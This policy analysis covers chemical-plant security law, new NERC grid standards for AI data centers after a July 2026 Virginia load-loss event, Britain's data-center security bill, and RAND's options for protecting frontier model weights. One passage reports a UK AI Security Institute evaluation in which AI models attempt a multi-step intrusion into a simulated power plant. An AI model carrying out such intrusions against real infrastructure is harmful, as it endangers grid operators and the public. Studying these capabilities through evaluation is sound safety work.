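CISA campaigned for renewal with estimates of the harm from the lapse. It had been vetting about 300 new names a day, and some months after the lapse it calculated that around 41,000 people had gained access to dangerous chemicals without being vetted, according to HSToday. After four months it estimated that at least 200 new sites had probably acquired listed chemicals. Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress* reported that the agency also said hundreds of security gaps had gone unnoticed, because about a third of its visits had previously found one.

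The estimate of hundreds of gaps is plausible. At the June 2023 rate, CISA would have made nearly 700 compliance inspections in four months, and a third of those is over 200. The vetting figure is probably less alarming than it sounds, because the program had found only 13 people on the watchlist among the roughly 500,000 it checked. At that rate, 41,000 unchecked people would include about one. Still, a single insider at a chlorine plant could do enormous harm, and the check may have discouraged others from applying. It cost only about $500,000 a year.

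These are all estimates of what CISA stopped doing. The agency has never formally assessed how the lapse affected security at the plants, according to GAO's September 2026 report *Chemical Security*. Without the program, it can't collect the information needed to identify high-risk sites, so it would struggle to make such an assessment now.

Rebuilding the program has also become harder. After the 2025 staff cuts, CISA had 52 people working on chemical security, down from 214 a year earlier. It has also sharply reduced the voluntary site assessments that were meant to help fill the gap. Company representatives told GAO that they had lost contacts who knew their plants well and that they no longer knew whom to call.

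The companies GAO interviewed missed the vetting most. GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer it voluntarily and ask Congress for authority if necessary. DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and resource problems. Those problems are real, since the checks involve sensitive personal data and people need a way to challenge a false match. But companies still can't find out whether a new employee is on the watchlist. Frontier developers might want similar help screening the people who can copy model weights. Congress could authorize such a service separately from the security duties, so that it would survive if they lapsed.

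### Tiers and expiry dates in an AI law

Sorting sites by hazard would suit AI well, because few sites hold anything a foreign government would go to great lengths to steal. CFATS screened more than 45,000 sites and placed continuing security duties on about 7 percent of them. A site outside the four tiers spent about $3,300 on the program over ten years. Under a similar AI law, the regulator could send a short survey to every large data center and inspect only a handful. Companies would have to report crossing the threshold, so the regulator would not need to guess where the next training cluster was.

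The hazard would be harder to measure than at a chemical plant. Regulators can measure chlorine by weight and concentration, but the danger of a stolen model depends on what it can do and on what is already freely available. Training compute is the simplest stand-in, and researchers at RAND have proposed tiers based on it. The theft of a model also becomes less dangerous as other models catch up, so sites would need to move down the tiers over time. The law could give developers a reason to reduce the hazard themselves, as chemical companies did, by easing the duties on any site that deleted its copies of the weights.

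There is a reasonable case for giving an AI law an expiry date, because the technology changes quickly and a deadline forces Congress to look at the law again. The 2014 renewal of CFATS improved the program by adding the faster approval route and better vetting. But an expiry date also lets Congress end a program by doing nothing, and it gives anyone who can delay a vote bargaining power. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information now faces both risks. A stopgap keeps it in force until December 11, 2026, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Paul, who now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026).

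Congress could get most of the benefit of a deadline without that risk. It could require the regulator to review its thresholds and guidance every two years and report the results, while leaving the authority in force until Congress repealed it.

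## Data centers brought under grid reliability rules in 2026

No federal security law like CFATS applies to AI data centers, but the largest ones will soon face mandatory federal rules because of their effect on the power grid. During 2026, NERC wrote its first reliability standards for data centers under the same 2005 statute as its rules for power companies. That statute has no expiry date. The standards address disturbances that a data center can cause for others on the grid and would not stop anyone from copying a model.

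### How a data center disturbs the grid

The grid stores very little electricity, so power plants must produce almost exactly as much as customers are using. Their generators turn in step and, in North America, produce current that alternates 60 times a second (60 hertz). When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators meet less resistance and speed up, so the frequency rises. Voltage on nearby lines rises too. A sudden jump in demand has the opposite effects. The grid tolerates small deviations, but large ones can damage equipment or cause other machines to automatically disconnect to prevent damage, which can spread the disturbance.

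A data center can drop or restore hundreds of megawatts of demand in a fraction of a second, while large power plants take seconds or minutes to change their output. Some of these drops are protective. When a data center's equipment detects a dip in voltage, it switches the servers to on-site backup power, which keeps them running but suddenly removes as much demand from the grid as a small city uses.

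Training also makes electricity demand swing, because thousands of chips work in step. When they all pause, for example to save the model's progress, demand drops suddenly and then jumps back. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that engineers have seen swings of tens of megawatts even at an early, fairly small cluster (IFP 2026). Some operators keep demand steady by giving idle chips pointless calculations, which at a gigawatt-scale site wastes tens of millions of dollars of electricity a year. IFP worries that an intruder who took over a site's load-management software could cause such swings deliberately and repeatedly.

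### The Virginia event of July 22

At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a mechanical failure put a 230-kilovolt line out of service in Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. Dominion Energy is the local utility, and the area is part of the largest US grid, run by PJM. Protective equipment isolated the fault correctly, but data centers drawing about 2,970 megawatts still switched to backup power, according to PJM. The drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused data centers drawing another 1,099 megawatts to switch as well.

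Those preliminary figures from Dominion add up to slightly more than the drop PJM measured. Demand across PJM fell from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts in about a minute, a drop of nearly 4 percent, or roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) reports that frequency rose to 60.092 hertz. McLaughlin reported for Reuters that the voltage disturbance reached from Washington to Chicago.

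PJM told power plants to produce less and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, well under the 30 that NERC allows. It reported no significant harm to reliability. Still, this was the largest event of its kind that PJM had experienced, more than twice the size of two earlier ones in July 2024 and February 2025, and it was caused by a routine fault. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said of the data centers, "We feel they are disconnecting too early."

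Data center owners control much of the remedy. NERC investigated the 2024 event and found that customers' own protective equipment had disconnected all of the lost load, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a POWER Magazine commentary by an engineer who designs power systems for data centers. PJM had a similar problem with wind and solar plants that disconnected during minor disturbances, and in 2019 it approved voluntary guidelines for them.

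### From proposal to filing in seven months

NERC had begun work on binding rules well before the Virginia event.

- April 1: NERC proposed that "computational load entities" register with it, which would make them subject to its standards. The category took in sites with at least 20 megawatts of demand, connected at 60 kilovolts or more, if at least 1 megawatt of that was computing.
- May 4: NERC issued a Level 3 alert, its most serious kind. The alert told utilities and grid operators to improve how they study, monitor and connect data centers, and to report back. It put no duties on the data centers themselves, which NERC (2026) noted were not yet registered.
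- July 16: FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directed NERC to file mandatory standards by December 31, and a plan for further ones by March 1, 2027. NERC had already intended to file by the end of the year, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines."
- August 19: NERC raised the thresholds to 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts. It also replaced the single category with two, computational load owners and computational load operators.
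- October: The standards passed their final industry ballot, as Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported on October 15.
- November: NERC submitted its proposal to FERC, and PJM submitted a separate one, according to Patel.

NERC acted quickly, which limited what its first standards covered, as with the substation rule after Metcalf. The standards don't require "ride-through," meaning that a site stays connected during a brief dip or spike in voltage, so they would not have prevented the July event. NERC expects to add a ride-through requirement in 2027.

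### What a registered site would have to do

Much of the content of the three standards, CLO-001 to CLO-003, comes from rules that power companies already follow. *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), a briefing from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, summarizes the August drafts.

If a company wanted to connect a 300-megawatt training cluster under CLO-001, grid planners would study how the site would behave in normal operation, during short circuits and just after a disturbance. The company would have to give them data for a computer model of the site, including the settings that make it disconnect from the grid, how much of it is computing equipment and how the company expects to use that equipment. The company would update the data at least every 13 months and document that the model matched the installed equipment. The planners would define which changes to the site were large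 enough to require a new study.

Once the cluster was running, CLO-002 would require the company to send operating data to the grid operator and follow its instructions. The company and the grid operator would need a reliable communication link and a way to detect its failure, and the site's operator would have to train staff to take spoken instructions. CLO-003 would require instruments that record what the circuit breakers and main transformer do during a disturbance. After an event like the one in July, investigators could use the recordings to work out which sites disconnected first and why.

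The October version applies to sites that demand at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more. *NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation from the Texas utility CenterPoint Energy, reports that NERC expects data center demand to reach about 79,500 megawatts by the end of 2027 and that these thresholds would cover 86 percent of it. Frontier training clusters generally demand far more than 50 megawatts, so nearly all of those on the high-voltage grid should be covered.

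The duties belong to whoever owns or operates the site. A frontier developer that rents its cluster may do neither, in which case only its landlord would register. But the developer's software controls when thousands of chips pause, which can cause swings in the site's power use. Landlords will probably write limits on these swings into their leases.

If FERC approves the standards, a data center company that violates them could face the same fines as a utility, in theory more than $1.5 million per violation per day. Because these are not cybersecurity standards, the secrecy around cybersecurity violations wouldn't automatically apply, so customers might learn which companies had violated the standards.

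Brinckman expects FERC's approval in the first quarter of 2027, and Meier advised Texas companies to prepare for the standards to start taking effect that year. IFP, writing before FERC's July order, thought enforceable duties were unlikely before 2028. Both timelines could be right, since standards often take effect in stages.

### No duty to secure the site

According to Meier's summary, none of the three standards includes a cybersecurity or physical security requirement. FERC's July order mentions neither subject. NERC published voluntary security advice for large customers on the same day as its May alert. The advice recommends separating networks, controlling remote access, testing defenses with simulated attacks and planning with utilities for incidents.

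When NERC asked what its first standards should cover, ERCOT was the only commenter to raise critical infrastructure protection directly, and it suggested leaving it for a second phase. According to IFP, the drafters did not add security to the first phase or set a date for it in the second. In August, a NERC working group on large loads referred the idea of a security standard to a separate security group.

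Even a good grid security standard would not cover model weights. NERC is concerned with equipment that could disrupt the grid if someone misused it, such as cooling controls, backup generators and load-management software. The standards don't regulate where the weights are stored, who can read them or how much data leaves the building, so a company could comply with all of them while a foreign intelligence service stole its best model.

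The standards could add a small security risk, because utilities and grid planners would hold detailed files on how each large site behaves electrically, including the settings that make it disconnect. A saboteur could use these files to plan an attack on a site's power supply or on the grid. After the Volt Typhoon intrusions, utilities have good reason to guard them closely.

### The industry's objections

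For data center companies, the obvious drawbacks are compliance work and the risk of fines. Both are new to them because NERC's rules have traditionally applied to companies that own or run power plants and transmission lines. The law firm Steptoe, in *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, warned of "substantial" enforcement risk and advised companies to take part in writing the rules.

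NERC (2026) presented its August changes as a response to comments on the first draft. The April version could have covered a factory with a large server room, because it required only 1 megawatt of computing at a 20-megawatt site. The new definition applies only to sites that are mainly for computing. NERC's threshold remains below the 75 megawatts that Texas sets for large customers. By NERC's figures, the Texas threshold would cover 80 percent of expected data center demand, compared with 86 percent under NERC's own.

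Companies also had reason to fear being punished twice, because two existing standards already cover how customers' facilities connect to the grid. NERC is rewriting both to exclude registered data centers. Its first standards for data centers also omit technical details that are still changing, which gives companies some freedom in how they comply.

The harder dispute will be over ride-through. Data center operators have good reasons to switch to backup power early, since a bad voltage dip can damage equipment or interrupt their customers' work. Most of the harm from disconnecting falls on the grid, so a voluntary approach may not be enough. But changing settings or equipment at a finished site could be expensive. NERC's working group has proposed considering different start dates for sites that are already running or have signed connection agreements. Its draft would set a national minimum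 and let regions ask for more where their own studies justify it.

### Faster connections in return for security

IFP wants to use the wait for grid connections to fill the security gap. A utility has to study a large new customer before connecting it, and the queues have grown long. By February 2026, Dominion had requests for about 70 gigawatts, nearly three times its record demand. For a developer with billions of dollars of chips on order, connecting a year earlier could be worth more than almost any subsidy.

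In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider 14 principles for connecting large customers. One was a faster route for customers who agree to reduce their demand when power is short. IFP's "speed-for-security" proposal would open that route only to sites that also protect the systems affecting their power use. Among other things, a company would have to:

- list its grid-facing control systems and keep them on a separate network from its AI computing and office systems;
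- require more than one proof of identity for remote access, including by suppliers;
- install security patches and control changes to the load-management software and protective settings;
- tell the grid operator promptly about any cyber incident that could affect the site's demand;
- guard its own substations, backup power and related equipment;
- have an outside party confirm all this before the site first draws power, and periodically afterwards.

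These conditions were meant to be temporary. IFP also wanted FERC to order permanent security standards from NERC by the same December 2026 deadline.

IFP argues that the problem is urgent because AI is getting better at hacking. In one test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an AI has to break into a simulated power plant and disrupt its cooling tower. As of March 2026, the best model had completed an average of 1.4 of the seven steps. In May, a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all seven in three of ten attempts. IFP concedes that this doesn't prove anyone could use the model against a well-defended plant or data center. But the July event has since shown how much demand can disappear without an attacker, which makes a deliberate attack that does the same easier to take seriously.

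In June, FERC told regional grid operators to fix their own rules on data centers, which was less than the Trump administration wanted (Sorg and Paullin, 2026, *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*). The operators responded in November. PJM proposed studying new large customers and new power plants in a single one-year review, while others focused on flexible demand, customers who bring their own power supply, and clearer costs (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). FERC does not appear to have adopted IFP's security conditions. Its July order to NERC used the legal power that IFP had recommended, but not to demand security standards.

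The proposal's great strength is that it offers frontier developers electricity, which they need to train models. They can turn down a Pentagon contract with much less harm to their business. Companies would also have to finish the work before the site opened, when changes are cheapest.

FERC's authority limits what such a bargain could require. The 2005 law lets it approve standards for the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid, but only to keep that grid reliable. Those standards can cover cybersecurity, as the CIP standards do. A rule about model weights would have no clear connection to reliability, so a court would probably strike it down. FERC's power over how customers connect is less settled, because states have traditionally overseen service to retail customers. IFP stays within these limits by applying its conditions only to grid-facing systems. Separate networks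 and stricter controls on remote access would make it harder for a thief to reach the cluster through its cooling system, but they would do little to stop one who bribes a researcher or steals a password.

Developers could also avoid the security conditions by generating their own power. NERC's definition covers only sites that draw electricity through equipment connected to the high-voltage grid, so a cluster with its own gas plant and no grid connection would fall outside both the standards and the bargain. An isolated site can't disturb the grid, but its model weights are just as valuable to thieves, which leaves a serious security gap. The extra generators such a site needs are expensive, so security conditions alone would probably drive few developers off the grid. But some are already choosing their own power because of the connection queues, and faster connections would bring some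 of them back.

Sites that already have a connection have nothing to gain from the deal. By NERC's figures, data centers already running account for more than half of the demand it expects at the end of 2027. New sites would also have less reason to cooperate once connected. IFP's list includes periodic outside checks but no penalty for failing one, and a utility would be reluctant to cut off one of its largest customers. A milder penalty might work better. In a shortage, the grid operator could require sites that failed a check to reduce their demand first, since customers on the fast route would already have agreed to such cuts. IFP expected permanent NERC standards, backed by fines, to replace the temporary conditions, but NERC has not set a date for writing them.

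## Britain's decision to designate and regulate data centers

In September 2024 the British government designated all data centers as critical national infrastructure, a step American campaigners want for AI data centers. The designation took effect immediately. A year later the government introduced a bill to put binding security duties on data center operators, but those duties still had no start date in early December 2026 because Parliament had not finished with the bill.

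### What designation did on its own

Data infrastructure was the first new critical sector in almost a decade, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience Policy Statement* (2025). Ministers promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and help coordinating with the emergency services during an incident, but they set no security standards. Eighteen months later, the UK government's *Data centres*, a factsheet on the bill, acknowledged that data centers still faced "no minimum requirements for cyber security or operational resilience."

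Designation was more visibly useful to companies that wanted to build. A developer can cite it as evidence of national need when a local council objects, though it doesn't change planning law. In December 2024 and May 2025, Angela Rayner, then the minister in charge of planning, approved data centers in Buckinghamshire and Hertfordshire that councils had refused. It is hard to tell how much designation influenced these decisions, because the government wanted more data centers anyway and the developers could also point to a shortage of capacity.

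Separate planning reforms probably matter more. English councils must now give "substantial weight" to the national need for data centers, and developers can ask for a minister to decide instead of the council, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of Parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). Local opposition has grown nonetheless. In October 2026 the government published a voluntary covenant that offers "strategic" data centers quicker grid connections if they meet tests on, for example, environmental standards and skills. HM Treasury's *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) includes security among its five headings, so it loosely resembles the "speed-for-security" bargain that IFP proposed for the American grid.

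### Still a bill in December 2026

The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on November 12, 2025. The House of Commons passed it on June 16, 2026, and the House of Lords began its detailed examination on September 1, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* page. The Commons debated the Lords' amendments on November 24 and made its own changes, which the Lords were due to consider on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both houses must agree on one text before the bill can become law.

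Even then, the data center duties will begin only when ministers bring them into force through secondary legislation, the detailed rules made under an act. The government has given no date. Compliance Hub (2026), a website for compliance staff, predicts that most of the bill will take effect around 2028. If so, the first enforceable duty will come more than three years after designation.

### What operators would have to do

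The bill would extend the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations of 2018 to data centers. The regulations, which Britain inherited from the European Union, are the country's only cybersecurity law that applies across several sectors. Operators of essential services such as water, energy and transport already have duties under them.

The rules would cover a data center based on its rated IT load, meaning the power supplied to its computing equipment in normal operation. The threshold is 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts for an "enterprise" site that serves only its owner. Any frontier training cluster in Britain would far exceed both. The rules would also apply to data centers run for the government, except those run by the intelligence agencies or handling secret and top-secret government data.

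Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce the rules. The bill originally had it share the job with the science department, but the government proposed in committee to make Ofcom the sole regulator (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate*, 2026). Operators would have three months from designation under the regulations to give Ofcom their details.

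The bill's central duty requires operators to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the systems their service relies on and to limit the effect of incidents. The bill doesn't list those measures. The department will explain what counts as appropriate in a code of practice, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. Until that code exists, operators can't know whether Ofcom will expect them to withstand only criminals or also a foreign intelligence service.

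An operator would have 24 hours after learning of a significant incident to send a first notice and 72 hours to send a full report, with copies to the NCSC. It would then have to tell the customers likely to have been affected. The duty would also cover near misses. Under the present rules, companies across all the covered sectors filed a total of only 13 reports in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, largely because they had to report only incidents that significantly disrupted an essential service.

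Ofcom could demand information, enter and inspect a site, interview staff and order interim security measures. As introduced, the bill allowed fines of up to the greater of £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover for serious breaches, and £10 million or 2 percent for lesser ones. Four percent of turnover is about two weeks' revenue, whereas Duke Energy's record fine under the American grid standards was less than four hours of its revenue.

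The bill would also let the technology secretary direct a regulated company to act when necessary and proportionate for national security. As introduced, it set a higher maximum fine, 10 percent of turnover, for disobeying such a direction. The government gives the example of Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that hid in American utilities for years. If intelligence agencies learned that a similar group was targeting a British data center, a minister could order the operator to respond without waiting for Ofcom to find a breach. The American designation proposals would not give CISA a comparable power.

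### A modest estimate of the cost

In November 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its impact assessment, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The department expected the rules to cover 64 data center operators, some of which run several sites.

| Cost to one operator | Central estimate |
|---|---|
| Reading the new rules, once | £1,133 |
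| Physical security improvements, once | about £114,000 |
| Changing customer contracts, once | about £1,600 |
| Extra cybersecurity staff and contractors, each year | £181,000 to £211,000 (full range) |
| Proving compliance to the regulator, each year | £519 |

The total cost to the sector over ten years is £149 million in present value, with a range of £118 million to £214 million. That is roughly £2.3 million per operator, excluding incident reporting, which the department counted separately. By comparison, one planned campus at Blyth, in northern England, would cost £10 billion.

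These figures may be unreliable. The department had no survey of data centers' security spending, so it used averages from companies already covered by the NIS Regulations, such as utilities. It applied the same average to every operator, whether it ran one small building or a dozen large ones. The compliance figure is based on about 24 hours of work a year, which seems very little for a company facing inspections. Such forecasts can also be far too high, as they were for CFATS.

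Whatever the error, the estimate indicates how much security the department had in mind. About £200,000 a year pays for two or three specialists. The Pentagon expected its extra measures against state hackers to cost a larger contractor more than ten times as much each year. A code of practice aimed at SL4 or SL5 would cost British operators many times the estimate given to Parliament.

The department didn't put a value on the benefits. It calculated that the rules for data centers and managed service providers (companies that run other firms' IT) would cover their costs if they prevented 109 attacks a year, at £1.1 million per attack. Data centers account for about 16 percent of the combined costs, so to cover their share, they would need to avoid about 17 attacks a year, or one for every four operators. That is a demanding target, but the £1.1 million includes only the loss to the company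 attacked, and the main reason to regulate these companies is the harm to their customers.

The assessment's main example of such harm is an outage during a heatwave, not a cyberattack. In July 2022, two data centers serving a London hospital trust failed. Most clinical IT systems went down at three hospitals, and the trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology costs. Because the trust ran both sites itself, they would count as enterprise data centers and probably fall below the 10-megawatt threshold for that category, although the NIS Regulations already cover large health providers.

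### Landlord, cloud company and AI developer

The hospital example reflects the purpose of the NIS Regulations. Introducing the bill in the Lords, the minister said the regulations exist "to keep lights on, to ensure that taps keep running" and to protect the health service, according to Westminster Brief. Stealing model weights does not disrupt any of these services.

The bill would, however, cover theft by requiring operators to report incidents that compromise the security of their systems, even if service isn't interrupted. The department cites a 2023 case in which criminals stole personal data from a health trust, which didn't have to report the theft under the present rules. In this respect the bill goes further than the American definition of critical infrastructure, which depends on incapacity or destruction.

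The bigger difficulty is determining whose systems the duties cover, because an AI developer may rent chips from a cloud company that keeps them in a third firm's building.

| Company | Its duties under the British rules | Regulator | A theft those duties might prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building operator | Protect the systems that provide space, power, cooling and site security | Ofcom | An intruder hacks the door locks and attaches a device to a server |
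| Cloud company | Protect its cloud service (a duty since 2018) | Information Commissioner | Hackers exploit a flaw in the software that separates customers |
| AI developer | None for training a model or storing its weights | None | None |

If the thief bribed one of the developer's researchers or stole a password, the landlord and the cloud company could both comply fully with the law and never learn of the theft. The developer, the only company likely to notice, would have no duty under these rules to report it. Thieves can use such methods without going near the building, so this gap probably matters more than any weakness in the building's security.

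A developer that owned its site would count as an operator and be regulated by Ofcom. That would help, but perhaps not much, because the duty covers the systems that the *data center service* relies on. Ofcom could clearly ask about cooling controls and door locks, but it is less clear whether it could ask how many employees can read the model weights.

Regulators could also bring a developer under the rules by naming it a "critical supplier," a new category for firms whose failure would seriously disrupt an essential service. A company whose model helped run hospitals might qualify, but one still training its model would not.

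A late amendment may also bring AI developers under regulation. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on October 19, 2026, the government proposed powers to investigate AI cybersecurity incidents and stop them from recurring, with consultation and detailed rules to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes the clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. The clause would be difficult to use against a company with no staff or property in Britain, and most frontier training happens abroad.

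A month later, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still saw large gaps in the law. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten, including the lack of statutory access to models, mandatory incident reporting, controls on training and a power to stop dangerous activity. The gaps mostly concern what AI systems might do rather than who might steal them. But a government that can't require access to a model will also struggle to check how well its developer protects it.

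### How Europe, Australia and Singapore draw the line

The EU replaced the law on which Britain's regulations were based with a stricter directive, NIS2, which member states had to adopt by October 2024. NIS2 covers data center companies mainly according to their staff and turnover, whereas Britain uses a data center's capacity in megawatts. It also excludes data centers that a company owns and runs for its own use, so a developer's private training cluster could fall outside the European rules for data center services but under the British ones. The most visible enforcement has been against governments. In November 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for missing the deadline, and in May 2025 it sent 19 of them a further formal warning.

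Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act has covered data storage and processing since 2021. A commercial data center counts as critical if it mainly serves government bodies or holds important business data for the operators of other critical infrastructure. A cluster that only trained its owner's models would have no such customers, so it would fall outside that category. For sites that qualify, the government has an unusually strong power of last resort: it can authorize the national signals intelligence agency to intervene in a company's systems during a serious cyber attack. The regulator mainly educated companies in the first years and moved toward audits in 2024, so there is little public record of penalties by which to judge the act.

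Singapore's parliament passed a law in October 2026 that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers to have a license, with fines of up to S$1 million or 10 percent of local turnover (Lee, 2026, *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*). A license, which American nuclear reactors also need, gives a regulator more control than registration does.

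## A mandatory regime written for frontier developers

Britain's bill would regulate whoever runs a data center and mostly leave out the developer whose model is inside. A 2025 study for RAND by Mitch and colleagues focuses on the developer instead, sketching a binding security law for companies that train frontier models, two voluntary regimes, and a fourth option that relies on self-regulation. The law, which they call SAFE-AI, is hypothetical but detailed enough to compare with the record of older regimes.

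### What RAND studied

The researchers say they reviewed seven American security regimes, although their overview lists eight. Five cover the grid, reactors, chemical plants and the two kinds of defense work. The other three protect medical records (HIPAA), payment card data (PCI DSS) and the cloud services that federal agencies use (FedRAMP). The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025. Few worked for an AI developer at the time, and some federal officials were reluctant to take part during the change of administration.

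From the cases, the researchers concluded that a regime needs four things.

- Its leaders need legal authority, money and expertise. The office that enforces HIPAA lost 30 percent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while breaches and complaints rose sharply.
- It needs security requirements, which may be prescriptive, outcome-based, scaled to each company's risk, or a mixture.
- It needs a way to verify compliance. The health department at first relied mainly on companies' self-assessments. When it began auditing companies, it found many without basic safeguards.
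- It needs means of enforcement, such as fines, the loss of a license or contract, and bad publicity.

A weakness in one of these can undermine the rest. FedRAMP approved cloud providers so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones. Some of the tools that scan companies' payment systems missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

Public data didn't show which kind of regime gives the best security, so the researchers rated the options for AI by informed judgment rather than measurement.

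### How SAFE-AI would work

Congress would pass a statute covering developers of high-risk general-purpose models. The regulator, the AI Safety and Security Institute, would develop from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that writes guidance and evaluates models with developers' consent. The new agency could set requirements, inspect companies and punish violations. A five-member board, appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, would make its major decisions.

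A developer would first register its training runs through a secure portal, reporting the type of model, the source of the computing power and the estimated training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The compute would determine the developer's tier. RAND gives these thresholds as an illustration:

| Tier | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (high risk) | More than 10²⁶ operations | A security plan for stopping state attackers, regular audits, government penetration tests, continuous reporting |
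| 2 (medium risk) | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | A security plan that meets the baseline standards, yearly audits |
| 3 (low risk) | Less than 10²³ | Registration, baseline standards, self-certification |

Developers in the top two tiers would look for weaknesses in their systems, staffing and supply chains, then write a security plan. The agency would review the plan and send inspectors to check that the developer was following it, much as CFATS did with chemical plants. The baseline standards would be prescriptive. Tier 1 developers would also have to meet outcome-based standards, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering model weights.

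Inspectors would visit sites, interview engineers and executives, and compare what they found with the plan. Developers would report significant incidents within 72 hours, submit the results of regular network scans and file a security report every quarter. Employees could report violations to the agency in confidence.

Teams from the National Security Agency or CISA would also try to break in. Some government teams can use classified intelligence to imitate how a particular foreign spy agency works, which most commercial testers can't do, and government teams can also keep trying for longer. CISA once spent about eight months attacking a federal agency's network, while commercial tests typically last two or three months. Mitch and colleagues suggest that a wary developer could start with a cooperative exercise, in which its own defenders watch the attack as it happens.

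A developer that failed an audit would usually get a corrective action plan first, with perhaps 90 days to fix a moderate problem and 30 days to fix a critical one. If it missed the deadline, it could face fines on a rising scale:

- $100,000 to $500,000 for each moderate violation, such as missing documents or a late incident report;
- $500,000 to $10 million for a significant one, such as repeatedly failing to put core security measures in place;
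- at least $10 million for a critical one, such as willful negligence, plus a daily fine of, for instance, $5 million until the developer fixes it.

A footnote weakens this scale by capping total fines at a fixed share of annual revenue, for example 2 percent. A developer with revenue of $20 billion could owe up to $400 million, a cap that a single critical violation would reach after 78 days. But a start-up with $10 million in revenue would owe at most $200,000, even if investors had given it billions to train a Tier 1 model. A cap based on compute spending would fit such companies better.

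The agency could also publish the names of violators and suspend training or deployment until a developer fixed a serious problem. Developers would probably fear suspension most, because it would idle a cluster worth billions of dollars. Suspension would also matter most for security, since 30 days is a long time to leave a critical weakness open when a thief might need only a few days to copy the weights.

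### The three alternatives

The first alternative, SecureAI, would make security a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. The White House budget office could create it without a new statute, and FedRAMP would run it. Outside assessors would test each developer, and authorization would last perhaps two years. Like other procurement rules, it would bind only companies that want to sell to the government.

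Under the second, developers would set up a consortium, the Frontier AI Security Standards Organization (FASSO), to write standards, accredit auditors and publish a register of certified models. Joining would be voluntary, but members would have to accept FASSO's decisions. A member that didn't fix its failings could lose its certificate and have those failings made public.

The last option is self-regulation with more government help. Agencies would share intelligence with developers, test their defenses and help screen their staff. One form of screening would check employees for ties to foreign intelligence services without giving them a security clearance, so it could include foreign nationals. The government would need new legal authority to offer this screening.

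RAND rates the four options as follows. In the last column, "low" means a heavy burden.

| Option | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Keeps burden on industry down |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | High | High | Low |
| SecureAI | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| FASSO | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High |

The "high" rating for compliance with SAFE-AI seems generous. It is based partly on the fact that a statute would apply to every high-risk developer, but companies don't always obey the laws that cover them, as the early CFATS inspections showed.

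The security ratings don't quite match the designs either. RAND says SAFE-AI would set the highest bar, but its standards would generally aim for SL3 and SL4, while SecureAI would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle secret and top-secret data. SL5 is still only a goal, so SAFE-AI's lower target may be more realistic.

FASSO's one real advantage is that developers' own engineers may know best which measures stop attackers at a reasonable cost. But a consortium can't compel anyone to join, and thieves could target whichever developer stayed out. The consortium would also have to be willing to publicly embarrass its own members.

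Mitch and colleagues don't choose among the four options, but argue that the choice depends mainly on how much harm a stolen or compromised model could do. Officials who think a catastrophe is possible have reason to prefer a statute, while those who expect moderate harm may prefer a consortium or self-regulation. The main argument against a statute is that strict rules could slow American developers and help Chinese competitors that don't face them. That concern is reasonable if the rules are badly designed, but a successful theft would also help those competitors, probably faster.

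### Training compute as a measure of danger

Training compute is a practical threshold because developers can estimate it before training starts and would struggle to hide a very large run. If each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a month to reach 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold. It required developers above it to tell the government how they protected their model weights, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

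But compute measures how much computation went into training a model, not what the model can do. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model in 2024 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of outside estimates for GPT-4, and V3 beat the original GPT-4 on most of the common benchmarks. SAFE-AI would put V3 in Tier 2, far below the threshold for government penetration tests. As training methods improve, more dangerous models will fit under any fixed threshold. Distillation can also give a small model some of a larger one's abilities with much less compute.

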